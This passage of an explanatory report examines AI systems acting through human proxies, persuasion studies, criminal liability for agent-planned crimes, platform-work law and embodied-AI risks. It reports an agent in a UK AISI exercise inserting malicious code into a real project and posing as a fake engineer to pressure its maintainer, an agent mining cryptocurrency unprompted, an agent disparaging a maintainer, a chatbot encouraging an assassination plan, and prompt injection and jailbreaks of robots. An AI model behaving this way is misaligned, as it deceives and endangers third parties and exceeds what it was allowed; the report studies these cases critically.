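### How to measure demand from agents

The numbers of profiles, listings and labels can all rise without an agent deciding to hire anyone. A better measure would be the number of jobs each month in which a worker did the task and was paid, the agent chose to hire without being instructed to, and no person approved the job. Researchers would need the marketplace's payment records as well as the operator's records of the agent's instructions and actions, because an escrow payment looks the same whether a person or an agent decided to hire.

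They could examine a random sample of about 300 jobs instead of every job, as with the robot trials. If the agent had made the choice in none of them, the true share would very probably be under 1%. They should count publicity stunts and tests separately, and check how many accounts hire again three months later. Novelty explains a tenth purchase much less well than a first, particularly on a site where programmatic channels supplied a disproportionate share of the listings in the first three days and only 24% after the first week.

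An experiment could measure something the records leave out, which is how much demand agents have for hired help when nobody has told them to hire. Researchers could give agents long tasks that each contain a physical step, along with a budget and several ways to get the step done, such as a courier, a shop's own delivery service or a hired stranger. The agents would keep any money they saved for the rest of the task, so hiring would have a real cost. The researchers would record how often the agents chose the stranger and the price at which they stopped doing so.

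## People who lend an AI their voice or act on its persuasion

For tasks that consist mostly of talking, such as a job interview or a sales visit, an AI system could use a surrogate, a human proxy who meets others face to face and speaks words the system has chosen. Psychologists were having people speak someone else's words decades before language models existed.

### Repeating words heard through an earpiece

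In the late 1970s Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments, began training people to repeat what they heard through a hidden earpiece. A microphone carries the conversation to someone in another room, the source, who decides what to reply. The person present, the shadower, speaks the reply aloud. With practice a shadower lags about a quarter of a second behind, roughly the length of a syllable. Milgram called the pair a "cyranoid", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, whose hero supplies a handsomer man with words to woo a woman.

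*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) recounts that Milgram supplied the words 11- and 12-year-old children spoke in interviews with teachers, and that none of the teachers noticed. He died before publishing a journal article on the method, and it went unused until Corti and Gillespie tested it systematically. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) describes an experiment in which 72 people, in small groups, interviewed either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor for 20 minutes. The boy and the professor each spoke for themselves in some interviews and repeated the other's words in the rest. The interviewers believed that the boy was speaking for himself even when he was repeating the professor's words.

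### When a chatbot supplies the words

Corti and Gillespie then replaced the human source with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". In three experiments at the London School of Economics, they compared people who read the chatbot's replies on a screen with people who heard a young woman speak them.

| What participants knew | Result with text | Result with a person speaking |
|---|---|---|
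| One of their two partners was a chatbot | 21 of 21 picked out the human | 18 of 20 picked out the human |
| Their partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or pretending to | 11 of 30 thought it was a pretence | 22 of 28 thought it was a pretence |
| Nothing about chatbots | 14 of 21 felt they had talked to a machine | 3 of 20 felt they had talked to a machine |

The last experiment most closely resembles the situation of an AI with a secret surrogate. Corti and Gillespie told 41 people they would spend ten minutes getting to know another participant. Two thirds of those who read the replies suspected a machine, compared with 15% of those who met the woman who spoke them.

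The 20 people who met her rated their comfort in the conversation at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for the people reading text. They rarely guessed the right explanation, but fifteen of them thought she was acting or following a script, and some thought the study was about shyness or autism. Being in a psychology laboratory probably made them more suspicious than they would be at a party.

Speech recognition was too slow and inaccurate, so a researcher also had to listen in, type the participant's words into the chatbot and read its answers into a microphone. Replies took four to six seconds on average.

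### What better models change

The chatbots of 2015 lost track of a conversation within a few turns, which current models rarely do. The delay would also be shorter. The voice assistant described earlier answers in about 1.3 seconds without an animated face, and a practised shadower would add a quarter of a second. A surrogate can also fill a pause by nodding or saying "hm". Most of what made people uneasy in 2015 should therefore disappear, though this is a prediction. Gillespie and Corti used echoborgs again and found that people tried hardest to clear up misunderstandings when they faced a person and believed the words were that person's own. But that work also used older chatbots. Repeating the experiment on 41 people with a current model would be inexpensive and would test the prediction directly.

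Better models also reduce the need for a surrogate. In the first experiment, having a person speak the chatbot's words raised its rating for seeming human from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but made no significant difference to the rating of the human partner, so the body mattered less when the words were good. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute text conversations judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it played a persona. A system that already passes for human in writing would need a surrogate mainly where someone has to appear in person.

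A surrogate keeps some control over their own body and speech. They supply the gaze, the posture and much of the tone, and by 2016 Gillespie and Corti had not yet tried having a program direct a surrogate's movements. A surrogate can also refuse to go on. But someone who repeats words a quarter of a second after hearing them starts the sentence before knowing how it ends, and may have told half a lie before recognising it.

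### Lending a face or a body

In ChameleonMask, which Kana Misawa and Jun Rekimoto presented in 2015, a surrogate wears a screen that covers their face and shows the live face of someone elsewhere. The remote person's voice is also transmitted, and the surrogate follows their directions. In a small pilot study, people could accept the surrogate as the person on the screen. That person was human, but a live avatar could supply a face and a voice in the same way. Unlike an echoborg, the surrogate wears an obvious mask, so the people they meet know that somebody or something else is speaking.

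A surrogate may know little about what she has agreed to, as in the film *Her*. Isabella offers to act as the body of the AI assistant Samantha. She wears a tiny camera and stays silent while Samantha talks to Theodore, Samantha's lover. Theodore, who agreed to the plan reluctantly, can't go through with it, and Isabella ends up in tears, blaming herself.

Isabella knows that she is acting for a program, knows what it wants her to do, and does it without pay, so by the usual tests she has consented. But what she knows about the couple comes from Samantha, and her agreement to join a happy relationship doesn't cover being pressed on a man with doubts. A real surrogate would have the same problem whenever the AI was the only source of information about the other person. That person's consent matters as well. Corti and Gillespie's participants learned the truth in a debriefing, which an AI with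 a secret surrogate would have no reason to provide.

### An AI against debaters and canvassers

A system that could persuade people to act for it wouldn't need anyone to speak its words. The best measurements of this ability come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online.

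In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. Those who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards the proposal than people who had chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

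The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of text it could produce quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their views more in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

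An AI speaking through a person would probably lose most of its persuasive advantage over a good human speaker, because reading one 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes and few listeners would sit through it. However, nobody in these experiments spoke aloud.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with participants who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

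Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people at random, so the conversations must have caused the difference, which anecdotes could not establish. The AI made the request on the researchers' instructions, and the participants brought little beyond a willingness to chat for pay. But the AI's lead over the canvassers was only about 15 pence, from money that people had just received. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect. The shift in political attitudes lasted longer, though it shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. A brief chat can evidently win a small favour on the spot. These results don't show whether it could persuade someone to give up every Saturday, and the researchers cite earlier work in which changes in attitude and changes in behaviour were unrelated.

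### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on strangers, though no one had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to break into a simulated network as an exercise. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic counts nine of that model's 43 runs as affected.

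In the most serious attempt, the agent found an internet domain in the test network's records and then saw the same domain in a real developer's email address. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting this developer's software would get it into the target, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). It proposed an update containing hidden malicious code to one of his programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

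Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was trying to improve his chances of an internship, spotted the code and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent replied from its first account that the update was harmless. It then posed as a German engineer called Lena Brandt, who backed this claim and pressed the maintainer, the developer in charge of the program, to accept the update. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the update.

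The agent devised the whole scheme, and the maintainer's only part was to run a project that was open to contributions. AISI had neither asked for deception nor forbidden it. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. The agent's records are mixed on whether it understood that the people were real. The case shows that a current system can start a pressure campaign on its own and that two people who checked the code could defeat it, but one case can't establish how often such campaigns succeed. AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because alert people, not technical barriers, stopped the agent.

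In a milder case outside a test, an agent allegedly published a post in February 2026 disparaging Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting tool Matplotlib, after he rejected its code because the project doesn't take submissions from agents. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that the agent apologised the next day. An agent's owner can prompt such a post, so this case is weaker evidence that the system took the initiative.

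### The man with the crossbow

Jaswant Singh Chail came up with his own plan to kill the Queen, and a chatbot encouraged him. The chatbot was a companion called Sarai that he had created in the app Replika. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes their exchanges from December 2021. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called that "very wise", and when he doubted he could get in, it told him he could. On Christmas Day, less than three weeks after he first called himself an assassin, police arrested him with a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (the paper wrongly names Buckingham Palace). In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years and found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

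Chail chose the target and the crossbow, held a grievance about British rule in India and had a serious mental illness. The chatbot approved of his plan, but it had no plan of its own and would probably have been just as supportive of a harmless one. The judge could conclude from the messages that they had contributed, but nobody can know whether Chail would have stayed at home that December without the chatbot. The case is good evidence that an agreeable program can strengthen a dangerous intention, but almost no evidence that a program can create one.

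### Users who post for a chatbot persona

In some accounts from 2025 onwards, people appear to have worked for an AI without pay. Adele Lopez collected examples in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Users, many of them talking to GPT-4o, came to believe that their chatbot had woken up as a persona with a name and a mission. They posted its manifestos, argued for AI rights, and shared "seeds", prompts intended to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

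It is hard to tell whether the user or the AI started this. GPT-4o was notably inclined to agree with its users. If a user asks an agreeable chatbot whether it is secretly conscious, it may adopt a persona that claims to be. If the user then asks how to help, the chatbot may respond with a request to spread the word. The user would remember a plea from the AI, despite having asked for it. Only the full conversation could show who started it, and people usually post just the striking parts.

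Lopez also found her cases by looking for people who were spreading such messages, so they can't show how many users met a similar persona and ended the chat. The messages could have spread without any system intending it. Texts with a request to pass them on will become more common than texts without one, as chain letters did long before computers. Still, the accounts suggest that some people will do unpaid work for what they take to be an AI's cause, which a £1 donation can't show.

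### Evidence of sustained and costly action

A strong case report would start with a complete record, from before the user first mentioned the idea. It would show the system proposing something the user had not been considering, and the user then spending a good deal of time or money on it over several months. Friends or earlier messages could help establish what the user wanted beforehand. Researchers would also need to know how many other people received the same proposal and ignored it.

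AI companies often release a new version of a model to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random, they could compare how many people in each group began posting on behalf of a persona. A rise only among those with the new version would mean that the model was causing the behaviour, not merely attracting people already inclined to it. The companies would need users' permission to link their conversations to their public posts.

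A charity could test whether an AI can persuade people to do something that takes time and effort, without deceiving anyone. It would ask people to do two hours of unpaid work a week, such as sorting donated food, and randomly assign each of them an AI coordinator, a human coordinator or an automatic reminder. Everyone would know which they had. The AI could talk to its volunteers as often as they liked, since the effect of a single conversation fades. In a further group, the AI would propose work that the volunteers had never shown any interest in, which would separate its influence from their existing interests.

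The charity would count how many volunteers in each group were still turning up after six months. If the AI's volunteers lasted as long as those with a human coordinator, and much longer than those who got only reminders, an AI might be able to keep some people working for it by conversation alone. If they dropped out as fast as the reminder-only group, an AI that needed someone to look after its servers would have to pay wages.

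## Who answers for what a human proxy does, and what the proxy is owed

An AI agent that can pay people to run errands can also pay them to take part in a crime without telling them it is one. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, uses mostly English cases to consider how criminal law would deal with this.

### A theft in four errands

Suppose an AI agent plans a theft and splits it into errands for four people. One hires a van, another rents a storage unit, and a third finds out when a warehouse is open. The fourth drives the van to the warehouse, collects a crate that he wrongly believes is the customer's, and leaves it in the storage unit. Each errand looks harmless, and none of the four sees the whole plan.

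The driver took the crate but wasn't dishonest. He is an innocent agent, a person who performs the forbidden act without knowing what makes it a crime. If a human planned the theft, the law treats the planner as the thief and the driver as little more than a tool. In an old case that Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child.

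The person who hired the van never touched the crate, so the question is whether they were an accessory, someone who helps or encourages another person's crime. Even slight help or encouragement can be enough. The Court of Appeal has said that answering "oh goody" to a man who announces that he will kill your wife would count as encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to help or encourage, and must know the essential facts that make the act a crime. The person who hired the van knew none of those facts. If someone suspects a theft and deliberately avoids asking, however, a court may treat that wilful ignorance as knowledge.

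Both rules assume that someone has a guilty mind. If the agent came up with the theft by itself, the law finds no guilty mind, because it treats a program as property, which can't intend anything or act in the legal sense. This is due to the program's legal status, not any finding about how it works. Krook thinks the chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail would probably have been guilty as an accessory if it had been a person. Conspiracy law doesn't help either, since it requires an agreement between at least two people, and a program isn't legally a person.

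A worker who knew about the theft can't avoid criminal liability by pointing out that the customer was software, because a court can convict an accessory even when it can't convict the main offender.

### Three ways to lose the culprit

Krook's main scenarios differ in how the agent's actions relate to what the user intended. In one, the user gives a lawful instruction, "make me lots of money", and the agent goes beyond it by starting a pyramid scheme and hiring people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user never intended a crime and the developer didn't foresee one, so a court could convict only those workers who knew what they were doing. As a real example of an agent exceeding its task, Krook cites a training run at the Chinese company Alibaba in which an agent began mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

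In another scenario, nobody can identify the user, who may have hidden behind a shell company or run a freely available model that needs no account. Without the user's prompts, investigators can't tell whether the user ordered the theft or the agent initiated it. The police can find only the four workers, so they have a strong incentive to hold the workers responsible. The messages the agent sent the workers may be the best remaining evidence against the user.

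In the last scenario, a team of agents hires further agents, which hire people. Krook compares it to a terrorist organisation whose cells know nothing of each other. A user who set up the team to commit a crime is still guilty. But if the user wanted something lawful, a crime may still result from an exchange between agents that different companies built, and it would be hard to show that anyone foresaw it.

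An outsider could also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The guilty person would then be the outsider, not the user or the developer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found no listing that resulted from such an attack, but warns that any agent connected to a hiring site is exposed if its defences fail.

Krook adds two scenarios, one with a user who openly wants a crime and one with a group of users. He then counts 20 combinations of scenario and party. The party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, depending on what it knew or intended, and is not liable in nine. This count makes the problem look bigger than it is, because five of the combinations involve the agent itself, which can never be liable, and a crime needs only one culprit. The law might find no culprit at all in four of the five scenarios,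 which is more informative than the count.

### Proposals for users, developers and workers

Krook rejects punishing the agents. A court could ban one copy of a model, but the user could open a new chat, and banning the whole model would penalise everyone who uses it lawfully. He also doubts that a person could approve every step, because agents make hundreds of decisions and approving each one would make the work very slow.

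For users, he proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, though he worries that it could catch researchers who test them. He also proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, which means a court could hold someone responsible without proving that they intended or knew anything. He bases this on the UK's Animals Act, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable if it escapes and hurts someone. The comparison suits compensation better than punishment, since the Act makes keepers pay for damage without making them criminals.

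For developers, Krook borrows the idea from Australian law that a company's systems and policies can reveal its state of mind. A company that released agents with hardly any testing could then count as reckless even if no single employee was. He also proposes strict liability for dangers to society as a whole, similar to the rules for factories that let chemicals into rivers. This is the most convincing of his proposals, because developers can test a model before release and can afford insurance.

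Workers would have to take reasonable care, for example by checking before they agree to accept a huge transfer of money at an agent's request. But Krook also wants strict liability for workers where a risk is common knowledge, which is much harder to defend.

### The case against strict liability for workers

A threat of punishment can make people more careful only if they could do something differently. If the driver in the example had asked who owned the crate, the agent could have sent him a convincing invoice, so the threat of conviction would not have prevented the theft. Convicting him would also put the heaviest burden on the person with the least information, who was probably paid about $25.

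Warning signs are less useful than they seem because few errands serve a crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 errands in 100,000 serve a crime, and that a warning sign appears in half of those and in 1% of the innocent ones. Workers would see the sign in about 1,005 errands, of which five would be criminal. If a worker went ahead despite the sign, the errand would be innocent 99.5% of the time.

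The hiring site can spot a planned crime more easily than the driver can, because it can see that one account has requested a van, a storage unit, a warehouse's opening hours and a driver. Requiring sites to look for such combinations would therefore prevent more crime than threatening the driver with punishment, although an agent could get around the requirement by using several sites.

Supporters of strict liability can answer that it encourages vigilance, and that a rule based on knowledge rewards people for not asking questions. The rule on wilful ignorance already deals with much of this. Lawmakers who wanted to go further could punish workers who ignore specific, published warning signs, such as a request to open bank accounts in their own name for a stranger, without making the driver guilty.

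### The responsibility gap

Krook calls the lack of a culprit a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. In Krook's account, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products. This no longer holds when a machine behaves in ways its manufacturer could not predict, because people are not usually to blame for what they could neither foresee nor control. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

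One reply is that some person always chose to deploy the system. That person gave the agent a goal, a payment card and access to a hiring site, and could have set a spending limit or asked to approve each job. People know that they can't predict exactly what an agent will do, so anyone who releases one knowingly takes a risk.

This answer works well for compensation. The law can require whoever deployed the agent to pay the owner of the crate, whether or not they foresaw the theft. It works less well for crimes that require intention. Choosing to run a risky agent is blameworthy, but someone who did only that didn't choose to steal and doesn't deserve to be convicted of theft. The answer also doesn't always identify one person. In the case of the invented German engineer, AISI had started the agent but Anthropic had built the model.

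The reply therefore leaves a gap only in punishment. A new offence of recklessly deploying an agent could cover much of what remains, with a penalty based on the risk taken rather than the crime that followed.

### What the law gives the worker

Even when an errand is lawful, the worker has reason to want certain things from the customer and the site. The most relevant law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. A newer treaty from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, covers similar ground worldwide. It is called the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026).

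| What the worker may want | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether the requester is a machine | The site must describe the automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them | Similar, before the work starts |
| To know the purpose of the job | No rule | No rule |
| A way to refuse or appeal | The site must explain automated decisions, and only a human may close an account | Workers may leave serious danger and ask for a review if they lose their account |
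| Pay when the customer rejects the work | The site must give written reasons and answer a challenge within two weeks | The site must review a refusal to pay money that is due |
| Safety | The site must assess and prevent risks, but only for employees | States must act to prevent injuries to all platform workers |
| Protection of identity documents | The site may not identify people by matching their faces or fingerprints against a database | The site may use personal data only for the legitimate purpose for which it collected the data |

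These duties fall on "digital labour platforms", and it isn't certain that a site like RentAHuman is one. A site counts as one under the directive only if it organises people's work as an essential part of its service and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. The operator of a site that only displays listings could argue that the site doesn't organise work, though RentAHuman also holds the payments and settles disputes. The ILO definition is wider, because it includes businesses that merely "facilitate" work.

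The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the website is based. It could therefore protect someone who today took a job like the one in Porto, where a worker walked in circles for €9.

A bigger weakness is that lawmakers had in mind a platform whose software manages the worker and whose customer is a person ordering a meal. When an agent does the hiring, the customer's software gives the instructions and judges the result. The directive clearly covers a company that sells an errand service and uses its own agent to direct the workers. It is much less clear whether it covers a private customer whose agent hires a stranger once.

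This matters when a worker is refused pay. If an agent decides from a photograph that a job isn't finished, the site's operator may argue that the customer made the decision. The worker could reply that the directive covers any automated system used to make or support decisions about earnings, and doesn't specify who must own it. Both readings are plausible. Neither would help the researcher who followed an Instagram page before the customer had accepted his application, because he had no agreement to be paid.

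The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide AI systems to design any system that deals directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. That should cover an agent that phones a worker, as Bengt phoned Vadim, but it is less clear whether it covers a written listing.

Knowing a task's purpose would help workers refuse to take part in a crime, but an AI planning a theft would lie about the purpose. The false statement would still help the worker as evidence that the AI deceived them. A true statement can count against the worker, because someone who learns of the theft and carries on is no longer an innocent agent.

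Safety protections depend on whether the worker is an employee. Under the directive, the law must presume an employment relationship with the platform when the facts show "direction and control", unless the platform proves otherwise. Someone who follows an agent's orders through an earpiece all day has a strong argument that somebody controls the work. But the agent can't be the employer because it isn't a legal person, and the directive leaves it to national law to identify the employer. The staff of Andon Market avoid this problem because Andon Labs formally employs them.

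Identity documents are the least protected. Many listings ask for proof of identity, though YeckehZaare's count includes anything that identifies the individual worker, not only passports. The directive's limits on personal data apply to the site, not to a customer who asks for a copy. General data protection law gives people a right to have such copies deleted, but that right is little help when they can't find the customer. A site could avoid the problem by checking the document and telling the customer only that the name matches.

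### How far states have complied

EU directives take effect mainly through national laws, and most states missed this one's deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, cites a count by EUobserver in which only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were on time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

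A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted eight states, including Germany, that had not even published a draft. The European Commission can take such states to court. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late. Until a state passes its law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

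Poland's draft would go further than the directive by extending the presumption of employment to intermediaries, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). That could matter if an AI agent hired people through a front company. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports a trade union researcher's warning that the Czech Republic might instead use the directive to weaken protection for other workers.

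The ILO convention is further from having any effect. The ILO's members adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with the United States voting against, according to Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. It takes effect a year after two states ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027, and then only in ratifying states.

### Gig work with a new client, or something else

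Many people would say that working for an agent is ordinary gig work. Couriers already carry sealed boxes for strangers without asking what is inside. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) points out that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo already use algorithms to hire people, assign them tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The worst problems are also familiar, and having a human customer doesn't prevent them. Human Rights Watch cites a survey in which food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

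The listings offer some support for this view. YeckehZaare scored each one by how much proof it required and found no clear difference between listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot and those labelled human in the share that required a lot of proof. The agent listings were more often for physical tasks, but the labels are too unreliable to give either result much weight.

The opposite view is that consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, and that people working for a non-human employer can't assume things they would normally take for granted. When a company splits up a criminal plan, at least one person in it knows the whole plan and may lose their nerve, warn the police or give evidence later. An agent can split up the same plan without any person knowing all of it. A worker who feels uneasy may also have no one to ask except the agent, whose answer could be false even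 if nobody decided to lie.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* connects this to "ghost work", the human labour that customers don't see behind services that appear automatic. On a site where agents hire people, the workers can't see who the customer is either.

The first view is mostly right about pay, safety and closed accounts. Workers need the same protections whoever the customer is, and the law mainly has to make sure that it covers an agent's decisions. The second view is stronger on blame and the purpose of a task. The driver would still learn little about the crate from a label saying "AI", since human customers can lie too. It would help him more to know that the site had checked the identity of a person who answers for the agent, and that he could reach that person before collecting anything.

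### Rulings and rules that would close the gaps

The EU's Court of Justice would settle much of the employment question by deciding whether a site that lists jobs and holds the payments "organises" work, and whether a customer's AI agent counts as an automated decision-making system when it rejects a job. National courts can refer both questions, most likely after a worker sues over a small unpaid errand. The Commission has to review the directive by December 2029 and could propose a change if the rulings go against workers.

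No court has yet ruled on how much a user must have foreseen to be criminally liable when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction. A court could decide this if a prosecutor charged such a user. Someone who told an agent to get a crate "however you can" should be easier to convict than someone who asked it to find a good price. Legislators could settle the workers' criminal liability sooner, with a statute under which a person who runs an errand for an agent is guilty only if they knew the essential facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

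Lawmakers could also require hiring sites to link every agent's account to a person or company whose identity the site has checked, and to keep the agent's instructions to workers for several years. Krook discusses a similar scheme, in which all of a user's agents would belong to one legal entity that a court could fine or bankrupt. Criminals would sometimes register under stolen names, as they do with bank accounts. But if the owner of the crate went to the police, they could start with the account and its instructions instead of having only the driver to question.

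## What users and bystanders risk from embodied AI

Guests in a house with a robot, or children watching one perform, usually can't opt out, whereas a person who runs errands for an AI agent can turn a job down.

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones. The physical, informational and social risks include injury, loss of privacy, misleading information and unhealthy attachment. Economic risks, such as lost jobs, also affect people who never meet a robot. In 2025 they found that US, EU and UK rules were strongest on injury and data, and that hardly any dealt with attachment. Several relevant laws were due to take effect after that.

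| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California's law on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Similar, with extra protection for minors |
| China's rules on human-like interaction services | July 2026 | Keep minors away from virtual partners, among other duties |
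| EU AI Act, transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers pay for harm from defects, including defects in software |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machines must meet safety requirements, including emergency stops |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight |

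### Injury from a heavy machine

A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick and reportedly escaped serious injury. The same model, Unitree's G1, had hurt a child at a festival in March when it swung its arm during a dance.

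Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But 100 newtons is only the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest, and the harm from a kick also depends on its speed and the area it hits.

Both cases show that a robot can hurt someone just by continuing to move when a person comes too close. A barrier around the stage would probably have prevented both injuries. The robots were apparently performing programmed routines, so neither case shows what happens when a language model controls the robot.

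A language model adds the risk of a bad decision. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, and note that a model that can identify a danger in the abstract may still act unsafely in a real scene. Outsiders can also mislead the model. In trials with real robots, researchers did this using text on posters and bags, and the attacks worked from various angles and in different light. Perlo and colleagues describe jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, which could make a robot dog or a driving assistant hit people on purpose. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often anyone gets hurt.

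A robot's weight can endanger people whatever controls it. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If a robot of that height fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. This speed is √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. Real robots bend at the joints, which changes the speed, but a toddler underneath could still be badly hurt.

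Falling also complicates the emergency stop. A factory arm can usually lock its joints when someone cuts the power, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that engineers must decide in advance what state a robot should end in when it loses permission to act. A robot carrying a pan of boiling soup might have to put it down and then kneel.

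The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has not finished its standards for such machines. Its standard for personal care robots, ISO (2014), does not cover toys, medical robots or anything faster than 20 km/h. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, but the replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in June 2026. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), objects that the revision contains no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. He also objects that it has no means of enforcement, but this is a weaker point because enforcement is normally left to the law.

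A separate ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that must keep balancing, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It wouldn't apply to an amusement park or a kitchen. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

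The law has moved faster on who pays for harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured bystander has the same claim as the buyer. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Perlo and colleagues asked who would be responsible when one company builds the robot and another supplies the model. The directive lets the victim claim against both if the model was defective. Not every foolish action by a robot counts as a defect, so courts will have to decide what level of judgment the public can expect from one.

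The danger is arguably still small. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), and the press has reported only a few injured bystanders. But many of those robots may be kept in laboratories, away from the public, and minor injuries might not make the news unless a video goes viral.

### What a home robot records and who can look

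Researchers have paid less attention to privacy than to collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety. The best-documented privacy cases come from robot vacuum cleaners, which are much more common than humanoids.

In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had photographed people at home, including a woman on a toilet. Contract workers who labelled the pictures had shared some of them in online groups. iRobot said that these were special development robots and that the households had agreed to the recording. That agreement is unlikely to have covered strangers sharing the pictures, and visitors wouldn't have signed it. In 2024 Australia's ABC reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes and shouted abuse through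 the speakers.

A humanoid robot's cameras can see more than a robot vacuum's, and people may watch through them by design, as 1X planned for NEO's remote operators. The robot's AI model can also leak information. Perlo and colleagues report that commercial robots have disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts.

Headsets record more about the wearer than about the house. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues identified individual players of a virtual-reality game from among more than 55,000, with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of head and hand movement. Removing someone's name from such data therefore does little to hide who they are.

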